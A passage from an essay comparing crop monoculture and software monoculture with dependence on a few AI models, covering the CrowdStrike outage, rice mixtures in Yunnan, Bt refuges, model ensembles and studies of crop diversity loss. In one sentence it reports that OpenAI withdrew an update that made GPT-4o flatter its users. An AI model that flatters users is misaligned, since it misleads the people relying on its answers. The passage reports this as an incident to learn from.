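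Some critics agreed that monoculture was dangerous but rejected diversity as the remedy. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize on a few types of aircraft, despite the risk of a shared design fault, because it makes the planes cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Bradner (2004) called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". With ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would threaten only about a tenth of an organization's computers, but Bradner doubted that anyone could find more than three.

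Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later found weaknesses in its argument. In *Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he observed that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of over a billion possible victims. Running two systems also takes more expertise, and one system that experts have secured may be safer than two that they haven't. Finally, he argued that "two is little better than one", because South American potatoes get their resilience from hundreds of varieties and a second system gives attackers another way in.

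Whether two operating systems are better than one depends on what counts as harm. Suppose each has a 10% chance per year of an attack that disables every computer running it, and the two fail independently.

| | One system on all computers | Two systems, each on half |
|---|---|---|
| An attack gets in somewhere | 10% | 19% |
| Every computer stops | 10% | 1% |
| Average share of computers stopped | 10% | 10% |

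A company that worries about a stolen customer list should prefer one system, because with two, a break-in to either would expose the list, while a hospital that has to keep some computers working should prefer two. But the 1% chance of losing every computer applies only if the two systems have no flaw in common. If half of each system's risk came from a shared component, that chance would be about 5%.

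With AI too, whether diversity helps depends on the kind of failure. If several AI agents can each send out confidential files, using different models gives an attacker more chances to find one that will. But diversity can help keep everyone from believing the same false claim, because a model that gets the answer right when the others don't is valuable even if it is no more accurate than them overall.

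Another group of experts recommended uniformity with some built-in variation. In 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Schneider (2008) reports in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that the experts expected this to prevent many break-ins that exploit badly chosen settings, since specialists could prepare one configuration with great care. But it would make flaws in the software itself more dangerous, so they recommended automatically varying details such as where a program keeps its data in memory. An attack that depends on exact locations will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009) called this combination a sensible defence in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

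Varying a program's memory layout works as a safeguard because attackers rely on details that don't matter to the program's users. AI assistants already vary their answers through random word choices, but this is a weaker safeguard because a false claim can survive any number of rewordings.

### A failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike caused the kind of widespread failure that Geer had feared from an attack. CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of intruders on customers' computers and regularly receives files describing new threats. One faulty file crashed the Windows computers that received it. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software expected 20 inputs and the file supplied 21. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and Mac and Linux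 computers were unaffected.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all those running Windows. But airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and the failure disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that the insurer Parametrix put Fortune 500 companies' losses at $5.4 billion.

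The CrowdStrike outage did so much damage because many of the company's customers provide essential services. The number of computers affected doesn't explain it, since the Storm worm may have infected just as many. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress that the company protected 298 of the Fortune 500 (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). Geer's proposed limit on operating systems would have reduced the damage if more of these customers had used Mac or Linux. But an official looking for products that dominated the world's computers would have had little reason to notice CrowdStrike. In *It Is Time to Act* (2024), Geer warned that specialist suppliers can create shared risks that the larger companies they serve cannot see. In AI, such a supplier might be a firm that sells training data or human ratings to several model makers.

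Earlier successes had hidden the weakness. CrowdStrike had introduced the feature involved in February, stress-tested it in March and sent out four updates for it without trouble. Meyers said the company's checks missed the fault because this kind of mismatch had never occurred before. Arthur Hooker's 1963 test of Texas cytoplasm was similarly limited because he had no sample of the new fungus. AI models' good record on familiar exam questions may likewise be a poor guide to how they will handle a new disease or an unusual financial crisis.

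The outage also fits the pattern of private gain and shared risk. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Barath Raghavan and Schneier (2024) argue that companies save money by releasing software quickly and doing without backups, while others bear most of the cost when it fails. They think the failure would have been minor if CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of users first. One per cent of the computers that crashed is 85,000. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

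CrowdStrike's customers would not necessarily have been safer without a shared supplier. Meyers compared its service to community immunity, because an attack on one customer helps the company protect the others. Fast updates made that protection possible, but they also let one mistake reach millions of computers in little over an hour. An AI company that corrects its model for everyone at once can introduce a new error just as quickly.

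### Frost and blight

The comparison is weakest for the pathogen. A fungus multiplies, spreads from plant to plant and can evolve to overcome a crop's resistance, but most AI errors do none of this. If a model gives one person a wrong answer about a medicine, that does not make it more likely to give the next person a wrong answer.

Ordinary errors are more like a frost, which can kill every plant of a tender variety in one night without spreading from plant to plant. A shared weakness can therefore do great damage without contagion, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage, when no computer infected another. But the damage is limited to those who have the weakness and meet the conditions that expose it, and a frost doesn't adapt when farmers switch to a hardier variety. Weitzman expected larger crops to attract more kinds of pathogen, whereas a model doesn't make more factual errors just because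 it becomes popular.

Deliberate manipulation is an exception, because attackers do adapt and have the most to gain from popular targets. In the *Monoculture* exchange, Geer noted that Windows had nearly all desktop users and drew nearly all the attacks. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to software flaws once they could no longer get in through badly chosen settings. Anyone who wants to mislead the public has a similar reason to target the most widely used AI assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

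Errors can also spread if they get back into training data. A model makes a false claim, people repeat it online, and later models learn it from those pages. An assistant that searches the web can repeat it even sooner. The error spreads if each page containing it leads to more than one new page on average, and dies out if corrections keep that number below one. This spread is usually much slower than a blight's, because companies take months to train a new model. Repeated training on AI output can also cause model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tests whether greater diversity among models reduces the damage, but only with small models, because experiments on the scale of ChatGPT would cost too much.

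### How quickly people can recover

AI companies can replace a faulty model much faster than farmers can replace a crop. Seed companies could not produce enough resistant maize until 1972, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users three days after releasing it in April 2025. OpenAI still had the previous version, much as breeders still had maize with normal cytoplasm. But if a fault came from text that every company had trained on, older versions and competitors' models might have it too.

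Stopping the cause of a failure also doesn't repair the damage already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but people had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of them working again. Correcting a model likewise doesn't undo the contracts people signed or the treatments they refused because of its answers.

Some users may never get the correction. The Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft software, even though Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Geer's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (Lawfare, 2014) describes an error in widely used internet security software that was easy to correct in the code but hard to remove from all the systems that contained it. Companies that run a chatbot on their own servers can avoid this problem, but developers cannot recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

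Above all, someone has to notice the fault. A wrong answer can be harder to spot than a rotting maize field or a crashed computer because it can look just like a right one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when AI systems fail in the same way, their agreement looks like confirmation. It recommends treating unanimous answers to unfamiliar or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single hiring algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because one ranking determines all the outcomes. That helps only if someone checks the right figures, which the hiring vendor pymetrics failed to do.

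People also have defences that plants lack. They can check an answer in a textbook or ask a pharmacist, provided they take the trouble and the other source did not rely on the same model. Copying a model also leaves the texts it learned from intact, whereas a new crop variety takes land from an old one, whose stored seed will eventually die unless someone plants it. Knowledge that people keep alive by using it can be lost in a similar way.

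### Four questions for any remedy

These similarities and differences suggest four questions to ask about any proposed remedy:

1. Does the harm spread? If it doesn't, moving half of a model's users to another model protects at most that half. If it does, the move may also protect some of the people who stay, as resistant plants can slow a disease on its way to susceptible ones.
2. Is the weakness truly unshared? A different company name is poor evidence. It is better to test whether the alternative gets questions right that the main model gets wrong, especially the kinds of question on which a mistake would do the most harm.
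3. How fast can a substitute be deployed? The clock starts when the fault first does harm, so the answer has to include the time it takes to notice the fault and to get the substitute to everyone who needs it.
4. Can what is lost be recovered? If a company can restore an earlier model and its users can undo their mistakes, a quick repair may be enough. An unrecorded language or a patient's life calls for precautions beforehand, even if they are expensive and usually turn out to be unnecessary.

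## Whether mixing protects fields and users

Growing several varieties in one field protects even the plants that are susceptible to a disease, because fewer of their neighbours can pass it on. The effect is occasionally dramatic, but on average it adds only about 2% to the harvest. People who use different AI models do not automatically protect each other like this, so each proposal for adding variety to AI needs its own evidence.

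### How a mixture slows a disease

Suppose each infection in a uniform field causes five more. In a mixture where only a quarter of the plants are susceptible, three-quarters of the spores that would have caused those infections land on plants they cannot infect, so each infection causes 1.25 more on average. In the fifth round, one initial infection leads to about 3 new infections instead of 3,125.

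This calculation assumes that spores are equally likely to land anywhere in the field, that the other varieties resist the fungus completely, that healthy susceptible plants never run out, and that no spores blow in from outside. The first assumption matters a great deal, because if the farmer planted the susceptible variety in a separate block and 80% of the spores stayed inside it, each infection would cause four more and the fifth round would bring 1,024 new infections. Even in a well-mixed field, each infection still causes 1.25 more, so mixing only delays the disease, but a delay is often enough because the harvest ends the epidemic.

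Resistant plants also catch spores before they reach susceptible ones, and a spore that fails to infect a plant can trigger defences that protect the plant against other strains. Newton and Skelsey (2023), in *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control*, tested how much mixing a field needs. They grew three pairs of barley varieties in Scotland in different proportions and compared the amount of scald, a leaf disease, with the amount expected from the same varieties grown separately. Replacing just 5% of one variety with the other reduced the disease by 25% on average, although two of the six combinations at that proportion had slightly more disease than expected. The best proportion, 65:35, reduced it by 58%.

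### Rice in Yunnan

The best-known success is a trial led by Zhu Youyong in Yunnan, in south-west China, where a fungal disease called blast often damages glutinous (sticky) rice. Farmers sprayed susceptible varieties three to eight times a season. *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) describes how farmers changed the project's design. In one of the first experiments, the researchers planted different varieties in neighbouring plots, and blast was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. Farmers in another village instead planted a row of glutinous rice between every four rows of resistant hybrid rice, as some people in the area had done since about 1983, and had far less blast.

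In 1998 the researchers extended this pattern to every rice field in five townships, and in 1999 to ten townships with 3,342 hectares of rice. Fan, Mundt and colleagues (2000) reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* that susceptible varieties planted this way had 94% less severe blast and 89% higher yields than when they grew alone. By the end of the second year, farmers had stopped spraying against blast.

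The size of the effect is convincing, because it appeared in working fields in two seasons and the researchers kept unmixed plots for comparison. The cause is less certain. The glutinous plants may have stayed drier because they were tall and stood in widely spaced rows, but in 2001 the researchers were still testing this explanation against others. The mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more per hectare than hybrid rice alone, but some of that gain presumably came from having more plants, since the farmers added the glutinous rows without removing any hybrid rice.

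Mixed planting covered 42,500 hectares by 2000. It spread quickly because it was simple and raised farmers' incomes, and because the project trained more than 7,000 farmers and aired video clips during commercial breaks in popular television programmes. It also suited farmers who harvested by hand, because a combine harvester would have had trouble keeping the two kinds of rice apart.

### The average field

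Most mixtures help far less. *Cultivar mixtures* (Reiss and Drinkwater, 2018) combined 91 studies of crops other than rice and found that mixtures yielded 2.2% more than the average of their varieties grown separately. According to the European Commission's summary, yields were also steadier from year to year, though not from place to place, and mixtures did best when researchers had chosen the varieties for both disease resistance and physical traits. Kristoffersen and colleagues analysed 406 Danish wheat trials from 19 years and found a gain of 1.4% overall and 2.4% without fungicide.

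The effect on disease is much larger. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, found that diversity reduced disease and other parasites by about 50% in crop experiments. The two results are compatible if disease is usually mild, since halving a disease that would have taken 4% of the harvest saves only 2%. In wild populations, Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent link between diversity and disease. Breeders know which varieties resist which diseases and can combine them deliberately, so unplanned diversity may be a poor guide to what a mixture can do. Consistent with this, *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification* reports that mixing two potato varieties reduced blight more when they differed more in resistance.

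Mixing can achieve little under severe disease pressure, as a trial in Bangladesh shows. *Mix and manage* (Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven mixtures of three wheat varieties, grown for three seasons and exposed to wheat blast, a relative of the rice disease. On average, mixing raised yields by 2% without fungicide and 1% with it. The best mixture had 25% fewer infected ears than expected, but mixing tended to make another leaf disease worse. The researchers repeatedly sprayed spores around the plots and kept the air misty, which may have spread the fungus so evenly that resistant plants could not shield their neighbours.

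The trial also shows that the average of the separate varieties is an easy standard for a mixture to beat. Without fungicide, the resistant variety yielded 2,822 kilograms per hectare on its own and 2,630 in its best mixture. The difference could be due to chance, but a farmer with plenty of resistant seed had no reason to mix. Bangladesh was short of that seed, so stretching it with another variety was still useful.

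Mixtures are more useful when nobody can tell which variety will do best. Creissen, Jorgensen and Brown (2016), in *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures*, chose their barley varieties partly to cope with scald, but only six plants caught it. The crop suffered from brown rust instead, and one variety tended to fall over. The mixtures still yielded about as much as the best single varieties and were less affected by differences between sites. This was because a sturdy variety grew more when its neighbours did badly and probably helped to hold them up. The evidence comes from one season at three sites within three miles of each other.

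Even a small gain can persuade farmers if mixing is easy. In Denmark, mixtures rose from 1–2% of the winter wheat area in 2014–2019 to about 40% in 2023, after seed companies began selling them ready-made and official trial results listed them beside single varieties. Danish farmers grow most of this wheat for animal feed, so they worry less than others about uniform baking quality.

Mixing may also work best alongside other measures. In *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies*, Vincent, Hill and Parnell (2025) used a computer model of a wheat leaf disease and found that mixtures were one of the weaker measures when used alone. Combined with later sowing, burying crop remains and biological controls, they could match a standard fungicide programme. Farms that used all these measures also sent fewer spores to their neighbours, who could benefit without adopting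 the measures themselves.

### Refuges

Mixtures protect plants from a disease, whereas refuges keep a protective trait effective. Some maize and cotton plants contain a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes them poisonous to certain insects. Suppose one insect in a million has two copies of a rare gene that lets it survive the poison. If Bt plants cover all the land, only these insects survive. They mate with each other, and their offspring are resistant too.

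If farmers plant a fifth of the land with crops that lack the Bt gene, about 200,000 of every million insects survive in this refuge, compared with an average of 0.8 on the Bt plants. A resistant insect will therefore almost certainly mate with an ordinary one. Their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene and die if they feed on Bt plants. This works if the Bt plants contain enough poison to kill insects with one copy and the refuge is close enough for the insects to meet.

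A farmer who plants a refuge loses some of the harvest, while the whole region benefits if the Bt crop keeps working. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore made refuges a condition of growing Bt crops. In the Corn Belt, farmers growing Bt maize with a single poison usually had to set aside 20% of their maize as a refuge. In 2009 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reported that about a quarter of farmers with Bt maize were breaking the rules. For many newer varieties with two or more poisons, companies mix 5% ordinary seed into the bag, so farmers plant a refuge automatically. But a caterpillar can move between the two kinds of plant and swallow a dose too small to kill it.

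The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, gives the clearest comparison. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges, and the insect remained susceptible for more than a decade. A campaign that also released sterile moths then eliminated it from American cotton. In India few farmers planted refuges, and the insect became resistant. The two countries differ in other ways, including the length of the growing season, so refuges may not explain the whole difference. In China many farmers planted cheaper second-generation hybrid seed, about a quarter of which lacked the Bt gene, and resistance declined, though no one had planned it.

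Refuges have not stopped resistance everywhere. Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière counted 26 cases worldwide by 2020 in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective, up from 3 in 2005. The resistant pests include the western corn rootworm. Many Bt plants were not toxic enough to it for refuges to work well.

### Users are not like plants

Most AI errors do not spread from person to person, so splitting a town's residents between two equally accurate assistants does not by itself reduce the number of wrong answers. Using two assistants helps if residents compare answers, if some residents need to keep working when one model fails, or if errors do spread, for example through web pages that later models are trained on.

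Most of the remedies that people have proposed for AI have a counterpart in farming.

| Measure for AI | Closest crop measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several models | Variety mixture | Paying for every model |
| Training or prompting for varied answers | Lines of one variety that differ in a resistance gene | Longer or weaker answers |
| Training again on the same data | Resowing the same variety | More computing, with shared gaps left in place |
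| Personalized answers | A different variety on each plot | Privacy, and answers that are hard to compare |
| Randomized decisions | A few rows of the second-best variety | Some worse choices |
| Judging before consulting AI | Refuge | Time, and some good advice ignored |
| Monitoring companies' shares | Survey of the land under each variety | Reporting, with no direct protection |

### Combining models

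Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a user accepts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on another 38.4%. If the models always fail together, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one model alone. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models. At that level the majority would be right about 84% of the time, assuming that the models are all right or all wrong together on some questions and err independently on the rest.

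Disagreement between models also warns the user that an answer may be wrong. Three independent models would all agree on 52% of questions and be right on 98.5% of those, so the user would know to check the other 48%. If the models always failed together, they would always agree, and the user would get no warning.

For forecasts, an exact rule shows what variety contributes:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

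Here "error" means squared error. If two models give chances of 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, has an error of 0.09, which is 0.01 lower because the two forecasts differ. Averaging the forecasts therefore gives a smaller error than the models' average error, but in this case a larger one than the better model's, much as the Bangladeshi mixtures yielded less than the resistant variety alone. Averaging makes sense when nobody knows in advance which model will be better.

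In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models to combine when a forecaster can use only five forecasts per question. They gave five models 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models with no more than three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

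Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. On a scale where 0 is the score for always saying 50% and 100 is perfect foresight, the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that leaving out either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, did not calculate confidence intervals. They also picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so some of its advantage may be luck.

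Other research weakly supports the same conclusion. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a program that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. The weights correlated at 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that letting models discuss a question improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also kept them from following one another, so some useful variety can come from what the models read.

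A forecasting company has a reason to pay for several models because it profits from better forecasts. Most people ask one assistant, and the company behind it has little reason to pay a rival for a second answer. Combining models may spread first among businesses with a lot of money at stake, as crop mixtures spread in Yunnan and Denmark, where they paid for themselves.

### More variety from one model

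Getting varied answers from a single model is cheaper than mixing several. In 2025 Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta published a training method called Diverse Preference Optimization. From several answers to the same request, it picks a good but unusual answer and a poor but common one, and trains the model toward the first and away from the second. This made the model's stories about 75% more varied, with little change in quality. Users can also ask for variety through verbalized sampling, a technique also from 2025, in which they request several answers and the probability of each. It made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a plain request did.

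These methods are promising for stories and for questions with several good answers, where they could bring out minority knowledge that the model has learned but rarely mentions. They do much less to correct false beliefs. A wrong dose of a medicine can remain after rewording, and a user who gets five different doses still has to find out which is right.

Japanese breeders developed lines of Sasanishiki, a leading rice variety, that were nearly identical except for their blast-resistance genes. Farmers who grew the lines together sprayed once a season instead of the usual four or five times, according to Mew and colleagues. The small difference was enough because it affected whether the fungus could infect a plant. Varying an assistant's tone or examples is more like mixing rice plants of different heights that all have the same resistance gene.

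*Monoculture Robust Learning* explains when training a model several times on the same data can help. The theory applies to programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Suppose such a program has a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If the mistake depends on random choices made during training, the chance that five versions trained with different random choices all reject the applicant is one in 3,125. If the mistake occurs because the training data happened to include nobody like the applicant, all five versions will make it, so the chance that they all reject the applicant remains one in five.

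*Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that reducing the second kind of mistake generally requires more data. In the worst case, cutting the chance that every version fails from one in ten to one in a thousand takes roughly three times as much. For the first kind, it shows that if a training method with fixed random choices nearly always makes the same prediction from a fresh sample of data, changing those choices gives versions whose mistakes are largely independent. But methods with this property need so much data that giving each version its own data is usually more practical. A bank that buys five models trained on the same records may therefore be paying for variety it does not get, as a farmer would be if five differently labelled bags held the same seed.

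### Personal answers and lotteries

Personalization, in which an assistant adapts to what it has learned about a user, would certainly make people's answers differ, but whether it would make them right more often depends on what the assistant adapts to. Suppose half the users believe a myth and the assistant tells everyone what they already think. Half the users are still wrong and are now more confident, yet the group appears to have a healthy diversity of views because two users picked at random agree only half the time. Qiu and colleagues worried about small echo chambers of this kind.

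An assistant could instead adapt to a user's circumstances. A farmer in Peru and a farmer in Poland need different advice about storing potatoes, and a model that knows where they live can draw on local practice that a general answer would leave out. The evidence for either outcome is still mostly theoretical. When the Yunnan researchers planted different varieties in neighbouring plots, the susceptible ones got no protection. Personalization could fail in the same way if it leaves users in separate echo chambers, not talking to each other. It also requires companies to collect private information, and it makes errors harder to find because no two users see quite the same answer.

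Randomness can add variety when models are used to make decisions rather than to inform beliefs. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that organizations that use machine learning to allocate scarce opportunities should often partly randomize their decisions. A model's scores are uncertain, and a fixed cutoff gives no chance to people who score slightly lower, even though they still have some claim to one.

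If ten employers share a score and a cutoff, all ten will reject an applicant who falls just short. If each employer held its own lottery that gave borderline applicants a 30% chance of an interview, that applicant would have a 97% chance of getting at least one. This could help applicants like those pymetrics screened.

How much a lottery lowers the share of good hires depends on how well the score predicts job performance. If 80% of applicants above the cutoff would do the job well and 75% of those just below it would, giving a tenth of the places to the lower group reduces the share of good hires from 80% to 79.5%. If only 40% of the lower group would do well, the share falls to 76%. Lotteries therefore suit choices between applicants who are almost equally likely to do well. So far, the case for them rests on arguments and calculations, not on trials with real employers. They are no use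 for factual questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

### Thinking before asking

People who form an opinion before consulting AI keep some independent judgment available, as a refuge keeps ordinary insects alive. The benefit is largest if somebody records and combines those first opinions.

Suppose a large crowd estimates next year's wheat harvest. Each person's error has a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2. An AI model is exactly as accurate as one person, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

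| How people use the model | Error variance of one person | Error variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They don't use it | 1 | 0.20 |
| Each person averages their own estimate with the model's | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Someone combines the people's first estimates, then adds the model's once | 1 | 0.17 |

Consulting the model halves each person's error variance but makes the crowd's average worse, because the model's error now enters everyone's estimate. If someone collects people's estimates before they consult the model, then adds the model's estimate with a weight of one-sixth, the combined estimate is better than either. People can still use the model for their own decisions afterwards. The calculation favours this method because it assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to people's, which is often untrue.

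Ordinary crowds already have some protection if they combine opinions with a median instead of an average. Spiro notes that the forecasting site Metaculus uses a type of median, so a minority of forecasters who copied an AI model might hardly change the result. This protection disappears if most forecasters copy the model.

Experiments suggest that people depend less on AI when they think for themselves first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when the AI simply explained its answers, but they liked these methods least. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether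 it was right or wrong.

People short of time will be tempted to skip the first step, as farmers were with their refuges. Employers could copy the seed companies' solution and build the step into the tool, so that a doctor's software shows the AI's diagnosis only after the doctor has entered one. This seems worth the trouble for medical scans, legal judgments and forecasts, where mistakes are serious and many people's opinions could be combined. It would be absurd to require it for every chatbot request. Doctors could also defeat the purpose by typing in careless guesses.

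### Monitoring concentration

Governments could also monitor how much people depend on each AI company. Competition authorities already measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. On Sensor Tower's figures for May 2026, the squared shares of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alone add up to about 3,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

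Market shares can fail to show the danger, however, because they don't measure shared errors. Suppose every model is wrong on 10% of questions. If everyone uses one company's model, two people picked at random are both wrong on 10% of questions. If three companies have equal shares and their models err independently, the figure falls to 4%. But if each model is wrong on 60% of the questions that another gets wrong, the figure falls only to 7.3%. The concentration measure would drop by two-thirds in both cases with three companies.

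Financial regulators have started more modestly, by tracking dependence on suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to report which technology suppliers they depend on, and in November 2025 the European supervisors used these reports to place 19 suppliers under direct oversight. Such reports can reveal that many institutions depend on one company, even a specialist like CrowdStrike, but not that two suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

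For that, officials would have to test the models themselves. Denmark does something similar with wheat. Before a company can sell a mixture, official trials check how badly it suffers from each of four diseases and whether its varieties ripen at about the same time. In the 2022–23 season, four of the eleven mixtures submitted failed at least one requirement. An AI regulator could likewise give the leading models the same questions about medicine, law and finance every few months and publish how often they got the same questions wrong. The tests would cost little compared with what companies spend on training. But Colorado's bean growers had a correct forecast for four years and kept planting the susceptible varieties, so the regulator would also need either the power to require a backup or customers willing to change suppliers.

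## Whether rare varieties and rare knowledge have been lost

Crops have lost diversity over the past century, but nobody knows how much. The commonly quoted figure of 75% began as a forecast for Europe. The evidence on knowledge covers a much shorter period. AI models give a narrower range of information than a web search does, though newer models give a wider range than older ones. Nobody has yet measured whether this has narrowed what people know or use.

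### Where the 75% figure came from

Down To Earth's *Ensuring human survival* (1993) reported a claim by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that crops had lost about 75% of their genetic diversity since the beginning of the twentieth century. Cary Fowler, who wrote the book *Shattering* with Pat Mooney, later explained where the figure came from in a comment on agro.biodiver.se's *Building the SDGs on dodgy premises* (2017). Erna Bennett of the FAO had told them that a planned European list of varieties that companies could legally sell would eventually eliminate three-quarters of Europe's varieties, and they put the figure in their book. This prediction about named varieties in Europe was then presented as a finding about genetic diversity worldwide. When Fowler worked at the FAO, he told the director general's office that this was inaccurate, but the office kept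 using the figure.

Others have since altered the 75% figure further. According to agro.biodiver.se's *Genetic erosion gets worse* (2011), a European Commission strategy dated the whole loss to the years since 1990. An FAO training text gives the figure but then notes that few systematic studies of genetic erosion exist. UN News' *Conserving plant genetic diversity crucial for future food security* (2010) repeated the figure while describing a new FAO report that did not try to quantify the loss.

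Luigi concedes in *100% sure that 75% is incorrect* that the true loss could still be about 75%. But to know, somebody would have to count the tomato varieties lost in Italy, the bean varieties lost in Mexico and so on for every crop and country, and nobody has.

### Old names and new ones

*Shattering* also reported that only 3% of the vegetable varieties in American seed catalogues in 1903 still existed in 1983. Heald and Chapman (2012), in *Veggie Tales*, found two mistakes in the study behind this figure. The study had compared the old catalogues with the contents of a government seed store, so a variety that gardeners could still buy counted as extinct if the store didn't have it. The study also contained an arithmetic error, and its own numbers gave a survival rate of 7.4%.

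Heald and Chapman compared catalogues with catalogues.

| Crop | Varieties on sale in 1903 | Varieties on sale in 2004 | 1903 varieties still on sale in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 408 | 1,536 | 45 |
| Garden beans | 185 | 771 | 34 |
| Cabbages | 544 | 81 | 21 |
| Beets | 466 | 92 | 13 |
| All 42 vegetables studied | 7,218 | 6,916 | 417 |

About 94% of the old varieties had disappeared from the catalogues, yet gardeners had almost as many to choose from as before. The choice may even have grown, because seed sellers in 1903 often gave one variety several names. The official who compiled the 1903 list later found that its 578 beans were only 185 distinct varieties and its 497 lettuces only 107. The table uses the corrected figure for beans. If sellers duplicated other vegetables as often, the 1903 catalogues contained about 2,200 distinct varieties, and the choice has since tripled.

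Counting varieties over a whole century can also exaggerate a loss. *National Geographic* wrote that fewer than 100 of the 7,000 apple varieties grown in the 1800s remained, but the 7,000 were all the varieties that American publications had mentioned over a century. Heald and Chapman estimate that nurseries sold at most 420 varieties at any one time around 1905, compared with 1,469 in 2000, including 435 from the nineteenth-century list. Private collectors had tracked down and propagated many varieties that people thought were extinct.

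These counts show how many varieties people can buy, which matters to a breeder looking for a useful trait. They don't show what farmers plant, and a few of the 1,536 tomato varieties could fill most of the fields. They also don't show how different the varieties are, since many varieties with different names can descend from the same few parents, as they did in American maize.

### Losing variants

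*Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars*, by van de Wouw, van Hintum and colleagues, combined 44 studies that compared the genetic diversity of cultivars, mostly cereals, released in different decades. Diversity was lowest in the 1960s and then recovered. Even in the analysis with the larger swings, diversity in the lowest decade was less than 9% below that in the highest. At least by this measure, breeders did not gradually reduce the diversity of their crops over the century.

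The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen varieties differ at a given gene, and it is barely affected by rare variants. Suppose 50% of varieties carry one version of a gene, 49% carry a second and 1% carry a third. Two varieties will differ about 51% of the time. If the rarest version disappears and the others settle at 50% each, two varieties will still differ 50% of the time, even though the crop has lost one of its three versions of the gene, perhaps the only one that resists some future disease.

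*Genome-wide reduction of genetic diversity in wheat breeding*, which counted the variants themselves in Canadian wheat, found a larger change. It compared the 20 earliest cultivars with the 20 most recent, classed 38% of the variants as retained, 44% as lost and 18% as new, and put the net loss of variation at 17%. Most of the lost variants had occurred in only a few of the early cultivars. By contrast, *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* reports a ninefold rise in diversity since the 1960s.

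All these studies start with cultivars, so they miss what was probably the larger loss, the diversity that disappeared when farmers gave up landraces. In *Genetic erosion in crops*, Van de Wouw, Kik and colleagues conclude from the literature that diversity most likely fell when cultivars replaced landraces and did not fall further afterwards.

The largest review, *Crop genetic erosion* (Khoury, 2021), also covers landraces and summarizes results from 232 original studies. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can find losses in some places or varieties and gains in others.

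| Where researchers looked | Studies | Found loss | Found diversity maintained | Found increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landraces on farms | 139 | 86% | 34% | 24% |
| Modern cultivars | 105 | 68% | 44% | 48% |
| Wild relatives of crops | 33 | 91% | 18% | 15% |
| Seed banks and other collections | 28 | 86% | 43% | 29% |

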